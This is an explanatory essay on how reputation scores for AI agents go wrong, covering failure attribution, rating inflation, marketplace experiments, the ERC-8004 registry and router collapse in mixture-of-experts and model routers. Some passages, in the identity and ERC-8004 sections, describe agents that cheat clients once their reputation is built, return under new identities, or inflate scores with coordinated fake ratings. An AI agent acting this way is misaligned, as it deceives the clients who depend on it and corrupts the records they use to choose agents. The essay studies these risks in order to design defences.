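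Credit can also be wrong in the other direction when agents work together. Suppose B succeeds on 40% of subtasks alone, and a checker finds and repairs half of its failures. The pair then succeeds on 70%, and if the orchestrator credits B with the joint result, it overrates B by 30 points. More results won't correct this while the checker stays, because the pair will keep succeeding on about 70%. B's weakness appears only when it works alone or with a worse checker. Scoring each agent by its marginal contribution is meant to exclude success that came from other agents.

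An orchestrator could read the log of a failed job to work out which agent caused the failure, but current models do this unreliably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on logs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. The models named the right agent in 57 to 82% of cases and the right step in 25 to 52%. Finding the step was harder in the longer logs, which averaged 29 steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised method that first narrows down the candidates. It names the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

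If a grader sometimes blames the wrong agent at random, the agents look more alike than they are. Suppose B caused 60 of 100 failures and A caused 40. A grader that blames the right agent 66% of the time will blame B for about 53 failures and A for about 47, so the gap shrinks from 20 to about 6. If B is the favourite and the grader tends to side with it when the log is unclear, B could end up with fewer failures on its record than A.

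Better logs make it easier to find which agent caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received and produced. Its default method found the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. An orchestrator that keeps only its subagents' summaries is in a similar position to a grader without the inputs, since it can't see where the work went wrong.

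If a checker should have caught an agent's mistake but missed it, Chen, Wang and colleagues assign the failure to the checker. This rule suits a developer who wants to know where the system could last have recovered. It works poorly for a reputation score, because the agent that made the original mistake could keep a clean record. The orchestrator needs to record both errors.

### One score shared by many orchestrators

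Sharing scores saves each orchestrator from testing every agent from scratch, but copies of one result can be mistaken for several independent results. There seems to be little direct research on how often this happens among AI orchestrators.

Suppose one orchestrator gives B ten subtasks and B gets lucky, succeeding on seven. Four other orchestrators copy the score of 0.70 along with its count of ten tests. A sixth orchestrator collects all five reports and treats them as 35 successes in 50 tests, when there were only ten tests. It then runs ten tests of its own, and B succeeds on four. Adding these to the ten real tests would give B a score of 0.55, and the work would go to A, which has a score of 0.60. But the sixth orchestrator adds them to the supposed 50, so B gets 0.65 and keeps the work. If B kept succeeding on 40% of its tests, the sixth orchestrator would need about 25 tests of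 its own to bring B down to A's score, instead of five.

Shared scores also remove disagreement that could expose an error. In the earlier example of a greedy orchestrator that tries A and B once each, B ends up with the work about 30% of the time. If ten orchestrators learn separately, typically about three will settle on B and seven on A, and anyone who compares their records will see that A does better. If all ten follow one shared score, they all choose the same agent. The chance that they choose B is still about 30%, so the expected loss is the same, but if they do, no orchestrator has a record of A's success.

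Separate graders can share errors even if they don't copy each other. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models grade each other's answers and found an average correlation of 0.61 between two judges' scores. Some of that agreement is healthy, because good judges should agree about good answers, but the researchers warn that it may also come from similar training data or shared mistakes. If the errors of n graders have a correlation of ρ, averaging their grades is worth only

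n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.3.

Pooling scores can still be much better than relying on an agent's assessment of itself. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models' average grades from their peers had a correlation of 0.90 with their accuracy, compared with 0.54 for their self-grades. To avoid double counting, orchestrators could share individual results, each with a run identifier, and calculate their own scores from them. This would remove duplicates, but not mistakes that several graders make for the same reason.

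### When ability rises to meet the reputation

So far B's true success rate has stayed at 40%. In practice, getting more work can raise an agent's true success rate. Developers often refine its prompt, connect it to better tools and fix the failures they notice, while its memory fills with notes about the project. B might reach 65%, which would make its once inflated score of 0.65 correct.

Concentrating work on one agent can help if agents improve with practice. Suppose two agents both start at 60% and each gains one percentage point for every 100 subtasks it does. After 1,000 subtasks, an orchestrator that divided the work equally has two agents at 65%, and one that gave all the work to one agent has an agent at 70%. The orchestrator may have first favoured that agent because of a lucky result, but staying with it was still the right decision. Switching agents would also mean redoing the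 tuning and the notes.

The same investment can hide a better candidate. If the tuning that raised B's success rate from 40% to 65% would have raised A's from 60% to 80%, the orchestrator loses 15 successes per 100 subtasks by keeping B. The current scores, 65% for the tuned B and 60% for the untuned A, are both accurate, so even a careful test of the two agents as they stand would favour B.

A fairer trial would give A the same tools as B, the relevant notes and a similar amount of prompt tuning before comparing the two. This takes more work than sending A a few subtasks, so it makes sense mainly when a lot of similar work remains. It would also show how much of B's improvement came from project notes that any agent could use, and how much depended on B itself.

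### A chain of five subtasks

Small errors in the scores matter more when a job needs every subtask to succeed. Suppose a job has five subtasks, and each fails independently of the others. If an orchestrator scores its agents at 90% when their true success rate is 80%, it will predict that 59% of jobs succeed (0.9⁵), when only 33% will (0.8⁵).

The final results don't show which agents are overrated. If four agents succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 80% of the time, about 52% of jobs succeed, and an orchestrator that records only the outcome of the whole job will give all five agents the same 52%. Checking each step would identify the weaker agent and could also save some jobs. If all five agents succeed 80% of the time and a checker repairs half the failures at each step, the success rate per step rises to 90% and the job's chance of success returns to 59%.

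## What online marketplaces show about reputation scores

An orchestrator that hires agents from other companies may have to rely on ratings left by strangers. Online marketplaces have had this problem since the 1990s. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* points out that their users may live thousands of miles apart and be unable to check each other's identities in person. Economists and sociologists have studied how ratings and popularity counts go wrong in such places, sometimes through experiments on real users. Some of the causes they found depend on human feelings, such as fear of revenge, and may not affect AI agents. Others depend only on who leaves a rating and what the next buyer sees.

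### Bad sales that leave no rating

In 2015, the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported that the median seller on eBay had 100% positive feedback, and that even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. One reason is that unhappy buyers often leave no feedback. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings* that this makes it hard to estimate buyers' average experience from ratings. They add that it's unclear how many sales a seller needs before the ratings reveal what kind of seller it is.

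Nosko and Tadelis instead counted positive ratings as a share of all sales, so a sale with no rating lowered the seller's score. This measure helped predict whether a buyer would return to eBay, which the usual percentage predicted poorly. In a large experiment, eBay ranked sellers with high scores on this measure higher in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return.

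Suppose agent A succeeds at 60% of its subtasks and agent B at 40%, and clients rate 70% of successes but only 10% of failures. After 1,000 subtasks each, A has 420 positive ratings and 40 negative ones, or 91% positive. B has 280 positive and 60 negative, or 82%. Both scores are far above the agents' success rates, and the gap between the agents has shrunk from 20 points to 9. If B's failures are also harder to notice, and clients rate only 2% of them, B has 280 positive ratings and 12 negative ones. Its score rises to 96%, higher than A's.

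This cause could easily apply to AI agents, because it doesn't require the buyer to be polite or afraid. An orchestrator might abandon a subtask that timed out and never record a result. Someone might discover a coding agent's mistake weeks after the orchestrator recorded a success. Inside one company, a program can log every subtask and mark the ones without a verdict. In an open market, leaving a rating takes time or money and mostly benefits other buyers, so an AI buyer would also need a reason to leave one. The eBay study involved people, and the bias among AI buyers could be much larger or smaller.

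### Revenge and kindness

eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other openly, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In 2013, the economists Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels reported signs of such retaliation in marketplace data and tested two remedies in the laboratory. In one, neither side could see the other's rating before leaving its own. In the other, buyers could leave an additional rating that sellers had no chance to answer. Both designs reduced retaliation and made the ratings more informative.

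A subagent in a programming tool can't retaliate, because it doesn't rate the orchestrator. Retaliation could still matter in a market where the same agents both buy and sell. An agent instructed to maximise its income might rate a partner leniently if that partner could rate it later. This is speculation, since Bolton and colleagues studied people, but hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them would be a simple precaution.

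People still rate generously when ratings are hidden. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market that already used hidden ratings. Employers hired people for remote work such as programming and data entry, then rated them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating grew from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data.

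Better work could explain such a rise, so the researchers looked for other signs of employers' satisfaction. For a time, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

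The researchers also trained a model to predict star ratings from the written comments of an early period, then applied it to later comments. The comments had become more positive, but star ratings had risen much more. By this estimate, more than half of the increase in star ratings over six years was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

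Filippas and colleagues think employers inflate ratings mainly to avoid harming workers. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a worker more than it used to, so employers become less willing to give one, and the average rises further. This explanation could be tested when the platform, after ten months of private ratings, began to publish each worker's average in batches, which made it hard for workers to identify who had left a bad rating. Employers had little reason to fear revenge, but their ratings could now hurt a worker's prospects. The formerly private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed.

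A grading program has no obvious reason to spare an agent's feelings or income. Language models might have learned some of this leniency from human writing, but the labour-market data don't show whether they did. More simply, a program's standard can shift when someone replaces the grading model or edits its prompt. If the new grader is more generous, an agent with mostly recent grades will look better than an equally good agent with older ones. The orchestrator can check for this by having the new grader mark a fixed set of old results.

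### Newcomers without a record

A buyer who prefers sellers with good ratings has little reason to try one with no ratings. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired people on oDesk, an online labour market, to test how much a first job helps a worker. She advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours, and 3,767 people applied at wages of up to $3 an hour. She hired 952 of them at random, rated their work and compared their later employment with that of the other applicants.

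Half of those hired would get a detailed comment if they earned at least four stars. The comment described their speed, their accuracy, how well they followed instructions and whether they met the deadline. The others could receive only a vague comment that they had been a pleasure to work with. The star ratings followed the same rules in both groups.

Among applicants with no previous oDesk job, 12% of those Pallais didn't hire found work there in the next two months, compared with 30% of those she hired and gave the vague comment. Average earnings were about $10 for the first group and $27 for the second. The same treatment made no significant difference to experienced workers, whom employers could already judge by their records.

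Detailed comments, by contrast, helped experienced workers more than newcomers. Experienced workers in the detailed group earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those in the vague group, and 69% found further work instead of 53%. Newcomers who got a job and a detailed comment didn't do significantly better than those who got a job and a vague one. Among workers with four or five stars, a comment revealing a missed deadline reduced earnings over two months by about $35.

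The timing suggests that the published rating helped workers more than the work experience or the fact of being hired did. Other employers could see immediately that Pallais had hired someone, but her ratings appeared nine to 11 days later. During the week of the job, the workers she hired were no more likely than the others to find other work, but they did better as soon as the ratings appeared.

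Pallais argues that employers try too few newcomers because the employer pays for the trial while others share the benefit. The same reasoning applies to orchestrators. Suppose B is the established agent, with a known success rate of 40%. A newcomer has a one-in-four chance of being as good as A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and otherwise succeeds only 20% of the time. Its expected success rate is 30%, so giving it ten trial subtasks instead of B loses about one success. If the trial reveals which kind of agent the newcomer is, the orchestrator can use the better of the two and gain an average of 0.05 successes on each later subtask. It would need 20 later subtasks to make up the loss, so an orchestrator with only ten left should keep B. If 100 orchestrators with ten subtasks each shared the result of one trial, they would gain about 50 successes in total.

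The problem comes from missing information, not from anyone's feelings, so it probably affects markets for AI agents too, although Pallais's experiment can't show how badly. Current proposals show signs of it. *Anduin* (2026) describes a marketplace reputation system that recommends agents to a buyer based on the buyer's own payments and those of other buyers who have paid some of the same providers. A new provider has no rating until one of those other buyers uses it, and a buyer who has made no payments sees no ratings. The paper suggests new buyers could start from a curated list.

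AI agents have an advantage over the applicants on oDesk, who couldn't pay an employer to try them. An agent's provider could offer free trial runs, and an orchestrator could test the agent on old subtasks with known answers, without risking a live job. Those tests would have to resemble the real work.

### Popularity and the first vote

Buyers may also see how often others have chosen a seller. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect of such counts with 48 songs by unknown bands. Their 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into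 eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

Downloads were distributed more unequally in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share of the downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. The researchers measured a song's quality by its success among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The first experiment arranged the songs randomly in a grid. When a second experiment showed the songs and their counts in a list, with the most downloaded at the top, success became still more unequal and less predictable.

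A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. An agent that starts with an inflated count of past jobs might therefore keep its lead even if every job added later is genuine.

Earlier ratings can influence later ones in the same way. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied about 100,000 new comments on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of the comments a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The next person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A single fake downvote had no lasting effect on the average score, because other users corrected it.

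AI agents could herd in the same way, since an orchestrator that treats a large number of past jobs as a sign of quality will add its own job to the count. But these experiments tested people, and language models may respond to popularity differently. Khan and colleagues found that some models preferred news accounts with fewer followers. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a closer parallel to herding in grades, where a low earlier score led most models to grade more harshly.

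A marketplace could copy part of the music experiment to find out which agents are really better. It could hide job counts and ratings from a random group of buyers, show them the agents in random order and record how those agents performed. Random order matters because buyers can favor an agent for its place in the list, as the assistants in Magentic Marketplace did when they mostly took the first proposal they received.

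### A public reputation registry for AI agents

Markets for AI agents have begun to build reputation systems. One of the best documented is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that no single company controls). The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries to help agents from different organisations find and trust each other without previous dealings: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients, and one for independent checks of agents' work.

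The first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when accepting the client's task. A later version kept this rule and added a score from 0 to 100. It warned that authorisation would only partly prevent spam, because someone could still use fake identities to inflate an agent's reputation. The version in use since January 2026 drops both the authorisation rule and the 0–100 limit. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can now give it almost any number as a rating, without showing that a job took place.

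In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on three blockchains that host these registries. They found that none of the three had a working version of the registry for independent checks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
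| Agents with at least one rating | 5% | 5% | 56% |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers' ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, 95% of registered agents have no rating. On Base, by contrast, at least 41% of all agents had a rating but no valid file offering a service when the study ended, so many of those ratings are unlikely to describe completed work.

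The registry's scores are also hard to compare because it stores star ratings, response times, yes-or-no checks and revenue in the same field. Labels don't fully separate them, since ratings labelled "review" mix a 0–5 scale with a 0–100 scale. If an orchestrator averages an agent's entries, one entry in dollars can outweigh hundreds of honest ratings.

Capping every rating at 100 would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding many perfect ratings. Suppose B has 100 honest ratings that average 40, and A's average is 60. It would take 51 false perfect ratings to put B ahead. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, they would cost about 14 cents. The median agent on Base for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received $0.70. Most agents have far fewer ratings than B. Among ratings that seem to use a 0–100 scale, a single perfect rating would lift the median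 agent's average to at least 90 on all three blockchains.

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since one service could fund many independent users. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to many agents, which looks more like automated rating than the opinions of separate clients.

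Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Fake ratings could therefore cause agents to be underrated as well as overrated. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether any buyer chose a worse agent or lost money as a result.

### Identities that are cheap to replace or sell

Even an honest rating is a limited deterrent to cheating if an agent can abandon its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep serving clients honestly or cheat once and start again under a new identity. Its reputation consists of its score and the length of the record behind it. Improving either one brings in more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could take.

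Suppose an agent's future profits are worth 100 under its current identity and 80 under a new one, and switching costs 5. Cheating then costs it 100 − 80 + 5, or 25, so it gains if it can take 40 from a client. A deposit of 20 that the agent loses if caught would raise the cost to 45 and remove the incentive. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, so an agent may put less effort into it.

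An agent can also erase an accurate record of failure by taking a new identity. Suppose B's score has correctly fallen to 0.40, but new agents start at 0.50. B can return under a new name and raise its score by 0.10. If the marketplace lowers the starting score to 0.30, B no longer gains by doing this, but A, a genuine newcomer, also starts at 0.30 and may never get the work that would show it succeeds 60% of the time. Easily replaced identities therefore make the newcomer problem worse, because they give buyers a good reason to distrust anyone without a record.

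A market's rules may also allow other kinds of exploitation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates markets of language-model agents and builds in five weaknesses of reputation systems. An agent can return under a new identity, earn a good reputation on cheap sales before cheating on an expensive one, take advantage of the delay before bad ratings appear, or cheat when it is about to leave the market. The fifth weakness is the lack of information about sellers with no history.

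An identity can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. In a discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer raised the concern that an agent's registered identity doesn't include the language model it uses. If A's owner switched to a cheaper model that succeeded only 40% of the time, the agent would keep the ratings it earned with a 60% success rate. The owner can also transfer the identity to someone else, and the old ratings would then describe the previous owner's work. A buyer could protect itself by testing the agent again after a change of model or owner, but the registry would have to record such changes.

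### Proposals for better records

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry give each label a fixed scale, limit how much any one reviewer can affect a score, and treat accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer. They also suggest replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, which extreme values affect less. This would work for graded scores but not for plain records of success and failure, because the median result is a success both for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

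Other proposals resemble the skill credentials that Tomašev and colleagues favour. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls for a separate reputation for each type of task, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests digital credentials that work like licences or certificates. An orchestrator would still need to know who checked the work and how.

A buyer can also limit the damage from a misleading score. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that if a buyer sets payment directly from a public score, nothing in the reputation system limits the buyer's losses. Starting an unfamiliar agent on small jobs would reduce the risk, but wouldn't by itself protect a buyer from an agent that behaves well until it gets a large job.

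Perhaps the most promising change is to link each rating to a payment. Xiong and colleagues want the registry to require proof of an interaction, or at least to show how many of an agent's ratings have such proof. They would also make ratings more expensive as their influence grows. This would discourage fake ratings, but it would also give real clients another reason not to leave ratings, and eBay's scores became so inflated because clients stayed silent.

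Public payment records would show how many paid jobs received no rating, so a registry could take unrated jobs into account, as Nosko and Tadelis did. The registry would first have to know which agent each payment was for, which Xiong and colleagues found difficult to establish. *Anduin* notes that several agents may share one account and suggests giving each agent its own account key, so that the registry could count each agent's paid jobs separately.

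## Trained routers that send almost everything to one expert or model

A trained router learns from examples where to send work. It can fail by sending nearly all of it to one or a few destinations regardless of the input, which is called router collapse.

Some routers sit inside a single neural network and choose among small parts of it, which learn at the same time as the router. Others choose among complete language models that are already trained. Choosing among complete models is much closer to assigning work to agents, but most of the theory of collapse comes from routers inside a network. Collapse has different causes in the two kinds of router, so a remedy for one may not suit the other.

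### How a mixture-of-experts network chooses

A language model passes each token, or chunk of text, through many layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many sub-networks called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described a design that later models simplified. A router, which they call the gate, gives every expert a score for the current token. It keeps only the k highest scores, a step known as top-k selection, and converts them into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

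y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here G(x)ᵢ is the gate's weight for expert i on token x, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2. The gate drops the last two and gives the first two weights of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27. The dropped experts have a weight of zero, so the network doesn't run them.

Training adjusts the gate and the experts together, changing each parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. An expert that didn't run on a token had no effect on the prediction, so it learns nothing from that token.

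Shazeer and colleagues found that the gate tended to settle on the same few experts. If one expert starts with slightly higher scores by chance, it receives more tokens and learns faster, so the gate raises its scores further. The researchers added random noise to the scores before selection, which helps spread the work, but they also needed a penalty for imbalance.

*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces this loop to two experts. An even simpler version shows how feedback alone could cause collapse. Let z be the first expert's lead in score, which gives it a share of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of the tokens. Suppose the lead fades unless training renews it, and that training renews it in proportion to the difference between the two experts' shares. With feedback of strength a, the lead settles where

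z = a × (first expert's share − second expert's share).

If a is 2 or less, the only solution is z = 0, and each expert gets half the tokens. If a is above 2, an even split is unstable, and one expert ends up with most of the tokens, 86% when a is 2.5 and 98% when a is 4. The two experts start out equally good, so it is random which one gets the larger share.

A neglected expert can also take a very long time to recover, even if it would now do better than the favourite. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that training barely changes an expert's weight when it is close to zero. With two experts and a constant advantage for the neglected one, its share x grows at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x)². Compared with an expert that starts with a 10% share, one that starts with 1% therefore takes about eight times as long to reach an even share,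 and one that starts with 0.1% takes about 76 times as long.

Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where the experts keep learning, every expert eventually has a positive share. The router can still look collapsed for a long time if the experts learn slowly. The model also has every expert contribute a little to each output. Under top-k selection, an unselected expert contributes nothing, so it needs some other mechanism to be selected again.

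The survey *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) cites a finding that about a third of mixture-of-experts layers in real networks drifted towards a single expert when balancing was weak.

### Methods for keeping every expert in use

The most common remedy adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, sent each token to just one expert and used the penalty

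α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ.

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i across the batch. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the penalty before multiplying by α is:

| Tokens sent to each expert (f) | Average probabilities (P) | N × Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |
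| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.36 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24.7%, 24.7%, 24.7% | 1.04 |

In the balanced case, the sum is 4 × (¼ × ¼) = ¼, and multiplying by N gives 1. In the fully collapsed case, only one term is nonzero, so the result is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training.

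Training can't adjust f smoothly, because f is a count, but it can adjust P. Since fᵢ multiplies Pᵢ, the penalty falls fastest when the router takes probability away from the busiest expert.

The last row of the table shows why a penalty close to 1 doesn't guarantee balance. A router that slightly prefers the same expert on every token will send every token to that expert, even though its average probabilities are nearly equal. The penalty still pushes the router toward balance, and a small change may be enough to reroute many tokens, but a developer should check the token counts as well as the penalty.

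Fedus and colleagues also limited how many tokens each expert could process per batch. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and 25% spare capacity, the limit is 312 tokens per expert. If the router sends 700 tokens to one expert, 388 of them pass through the layer unprocessed. In their experiments, typically fewer than 1% of tokens did so.

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens until it fills a quota. If four experts each take 250 of 1,000 token slots, they are equally busy and the network needs no penalty to balance their load. But several experts may pick the same token and leave other tokens unpicked. The method is also awkward for generating text, because a model that produces one token at a time can't compare each token with later ones.

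In bias-adjusted balancing, the router adds a bias to each expert's score before picking the top k as usual (*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, 2026). During training, the bias falls for experts that receive more tokens than average and rises for those that receive fewer. If two experts score 2.0 and 1.8, a bias of −0.3 on the first sends the token to the second. This method needs no extra loss term, so balancing doesn't compete directly with learning to predict text.

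According to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the penalty formula from Switch Transformers is still the dominant approach for large models. In the experiments in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the load under bias-adjusted balancing became drastically more uneven as the number of experts grew.

### Whether forced balance harms specialisation

Equal load could prevent experts from specialising. If half the tokens in a batch are computer code and only one expert in four is good at code, a strict balancing rule will send some of the code to other experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two purposes of balancing, preventing collapse and keeping the hardware equally busy, which can conflict here. The hardware works best with an even load because experts often run on different devices and the slowest device delays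 the rest, but the model may need uneven specialisation.

Removing the balancing is risky because collapse itself harms specialisation. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) notes that when a few experts receive most of the tokens, many of the others stay almost idle. Those idle experts then have little chance to become good at anything.

Whether experts can specialise by subject depends largely on how many tokens the program balances at once. If it balances within a small batch that contains only legal text, four experts must each take a quarter of that text, so none can become the legal expert. If it balances over a large batch with equal amounts of law, medicine, code and fiction, each expert can take one subject and still receive a quarter of the tokens. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), early models balanced over small batches, while Qwen3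 balances over the whole training batch and DeepSeek-V3 uses bias adjustment. Both newer approaches allow experts to specialise by subject.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts can be strongly specialised even when the load is perfectly balanced across them. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will produce both. Still, the proof and experience with recent models suggest that balancing does harm mainly when it is too strong or applied over too few tokens.

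Even a well-balanced router may choose badly. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. Their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight per token. For each token in a solution, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in place of the router's choice in the last such layer, and measured how much probability the model gave to the correct next token with each set.

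| Average probability of the correct token under the other sets | Share of tokens | Router's choice was best | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On the hardest tokens, the router chose the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick. But its choice was among the top ten sets 36.7% of the time, slightly above the 30% expected by chance, so it was usually mediocre rather than especially bad. The 20-point gap is also an upper limit, since the researchers found the best set by using the correct answer, which a router doesn't have in advance.

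Yoon and colleagues' explanation closely resembles selective feedback. The training loss measures only how well the chosen set of experts did, so it can't show that another set would have done better on the same token. Balancing makes neglected experts run more often, but it depends on total loads and doesn't show which expert suits which token.

The researchers then retrained only the last layer's router, using comparisons between sets of experts. This changed less than 0.001% of the parameters but shifted two models' results on competition mathematics. At least some of the better choices were therefore available without improving the experts.

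### Routers that overuse the most expensive model

Routers that choose among complete models usually learn from more information. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, explain that developers typically run every candidate model on every training query. The router can then learn how each model performed, including the ones it wouldn't have chosen, but it can still end up sending almost every query to one model.

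*When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) studied routers that work within a spending limit for each query. The router predicts how well each affordable model would answer, then picks the model with the highest prediction. On RouterBench, which stores the answers of 11 models to the same queries, the routers sent nearly 100% of queries to GPT-4 once the limit allowed it. An ideal router that knew every result and chose the cheapest of the models tied for best would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20%.

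Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, had already noticed this tendency in routers that ignore cost. After removing queries that no model solved, they found GPT-4 was the cheapest of the best-performing models for only 2.0% of RouterBench queries.

Both figures for the ideal router partly reflect luck. Many of the queries are multiple-choice questions, and a weak model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If three weak models guess independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them is right. The ideal router gives the query to that model, but no real router could predict a lucky guess. The share of queries that should go to GPT-4 is therefore probably higher than these figures, though almost certainly far below 100%.

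In February, Lai and Ye attributed routers' collapse onto one model to small prediction errors. At least two models tied for best on 94.9% of RouterBench queries, so an error of 0.001 could change which one the router picked. Routers still collapsed when tested on the queries they were trained on, so unfamiliar queries weren't the cause.

But small errors can't be the whole explanation, because random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. The researchers tested this in a revised version of the paper. With purely random errors, scores favoured the more expensive model about 50% of the time. Adding a small bonus for models that were stronger overall raised this to 68–79%, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers shuffled the same bonuses among the models, the figure returned to about 50%.

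A router can acquire such a bonus by relying too much on each model's average success rate. Suppose A costs more than B, their averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and a query is so easy that both would certainly succeed. If the router's predictions fall halfway between the truth and each model's average, it predicts 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. It then chooses A for every such query, and the extra money is wasted. A higher spending limit lets the router make this mistake more often, but doesn't cause it.

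The revised paper supports this account by splitting routers' scores into each model's average and a query-dependent part. In a router trained to predict performance, the averages alone favoured expensive models 98.6% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the query-dependent part alone. The preference was much weaker in routers trained to identify the best model directly.

This failure wastes money more than it lowers the success rate. It can happen even when the router doesn't overrate the expensive model's accuracy, because the router can correctly judge that model to be better on average and still overlook the queries on which a cheaper one is just as good.

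Lai and Ye's remedy, EquiRouter, is trained on comparisons between models on the same query. It learns to score the better model higher, or the cheaper one if the two are about equally good. In the revised results, it matched GPT-4's accuracy on RouterBench at 89% of the cost of always using GPT-4, while the best earlier router needed 98%. On the other three benchmarks, it needed 78% to 95% of the cost of always using the strongest model, although the costs on two of them were estimates based on model size.

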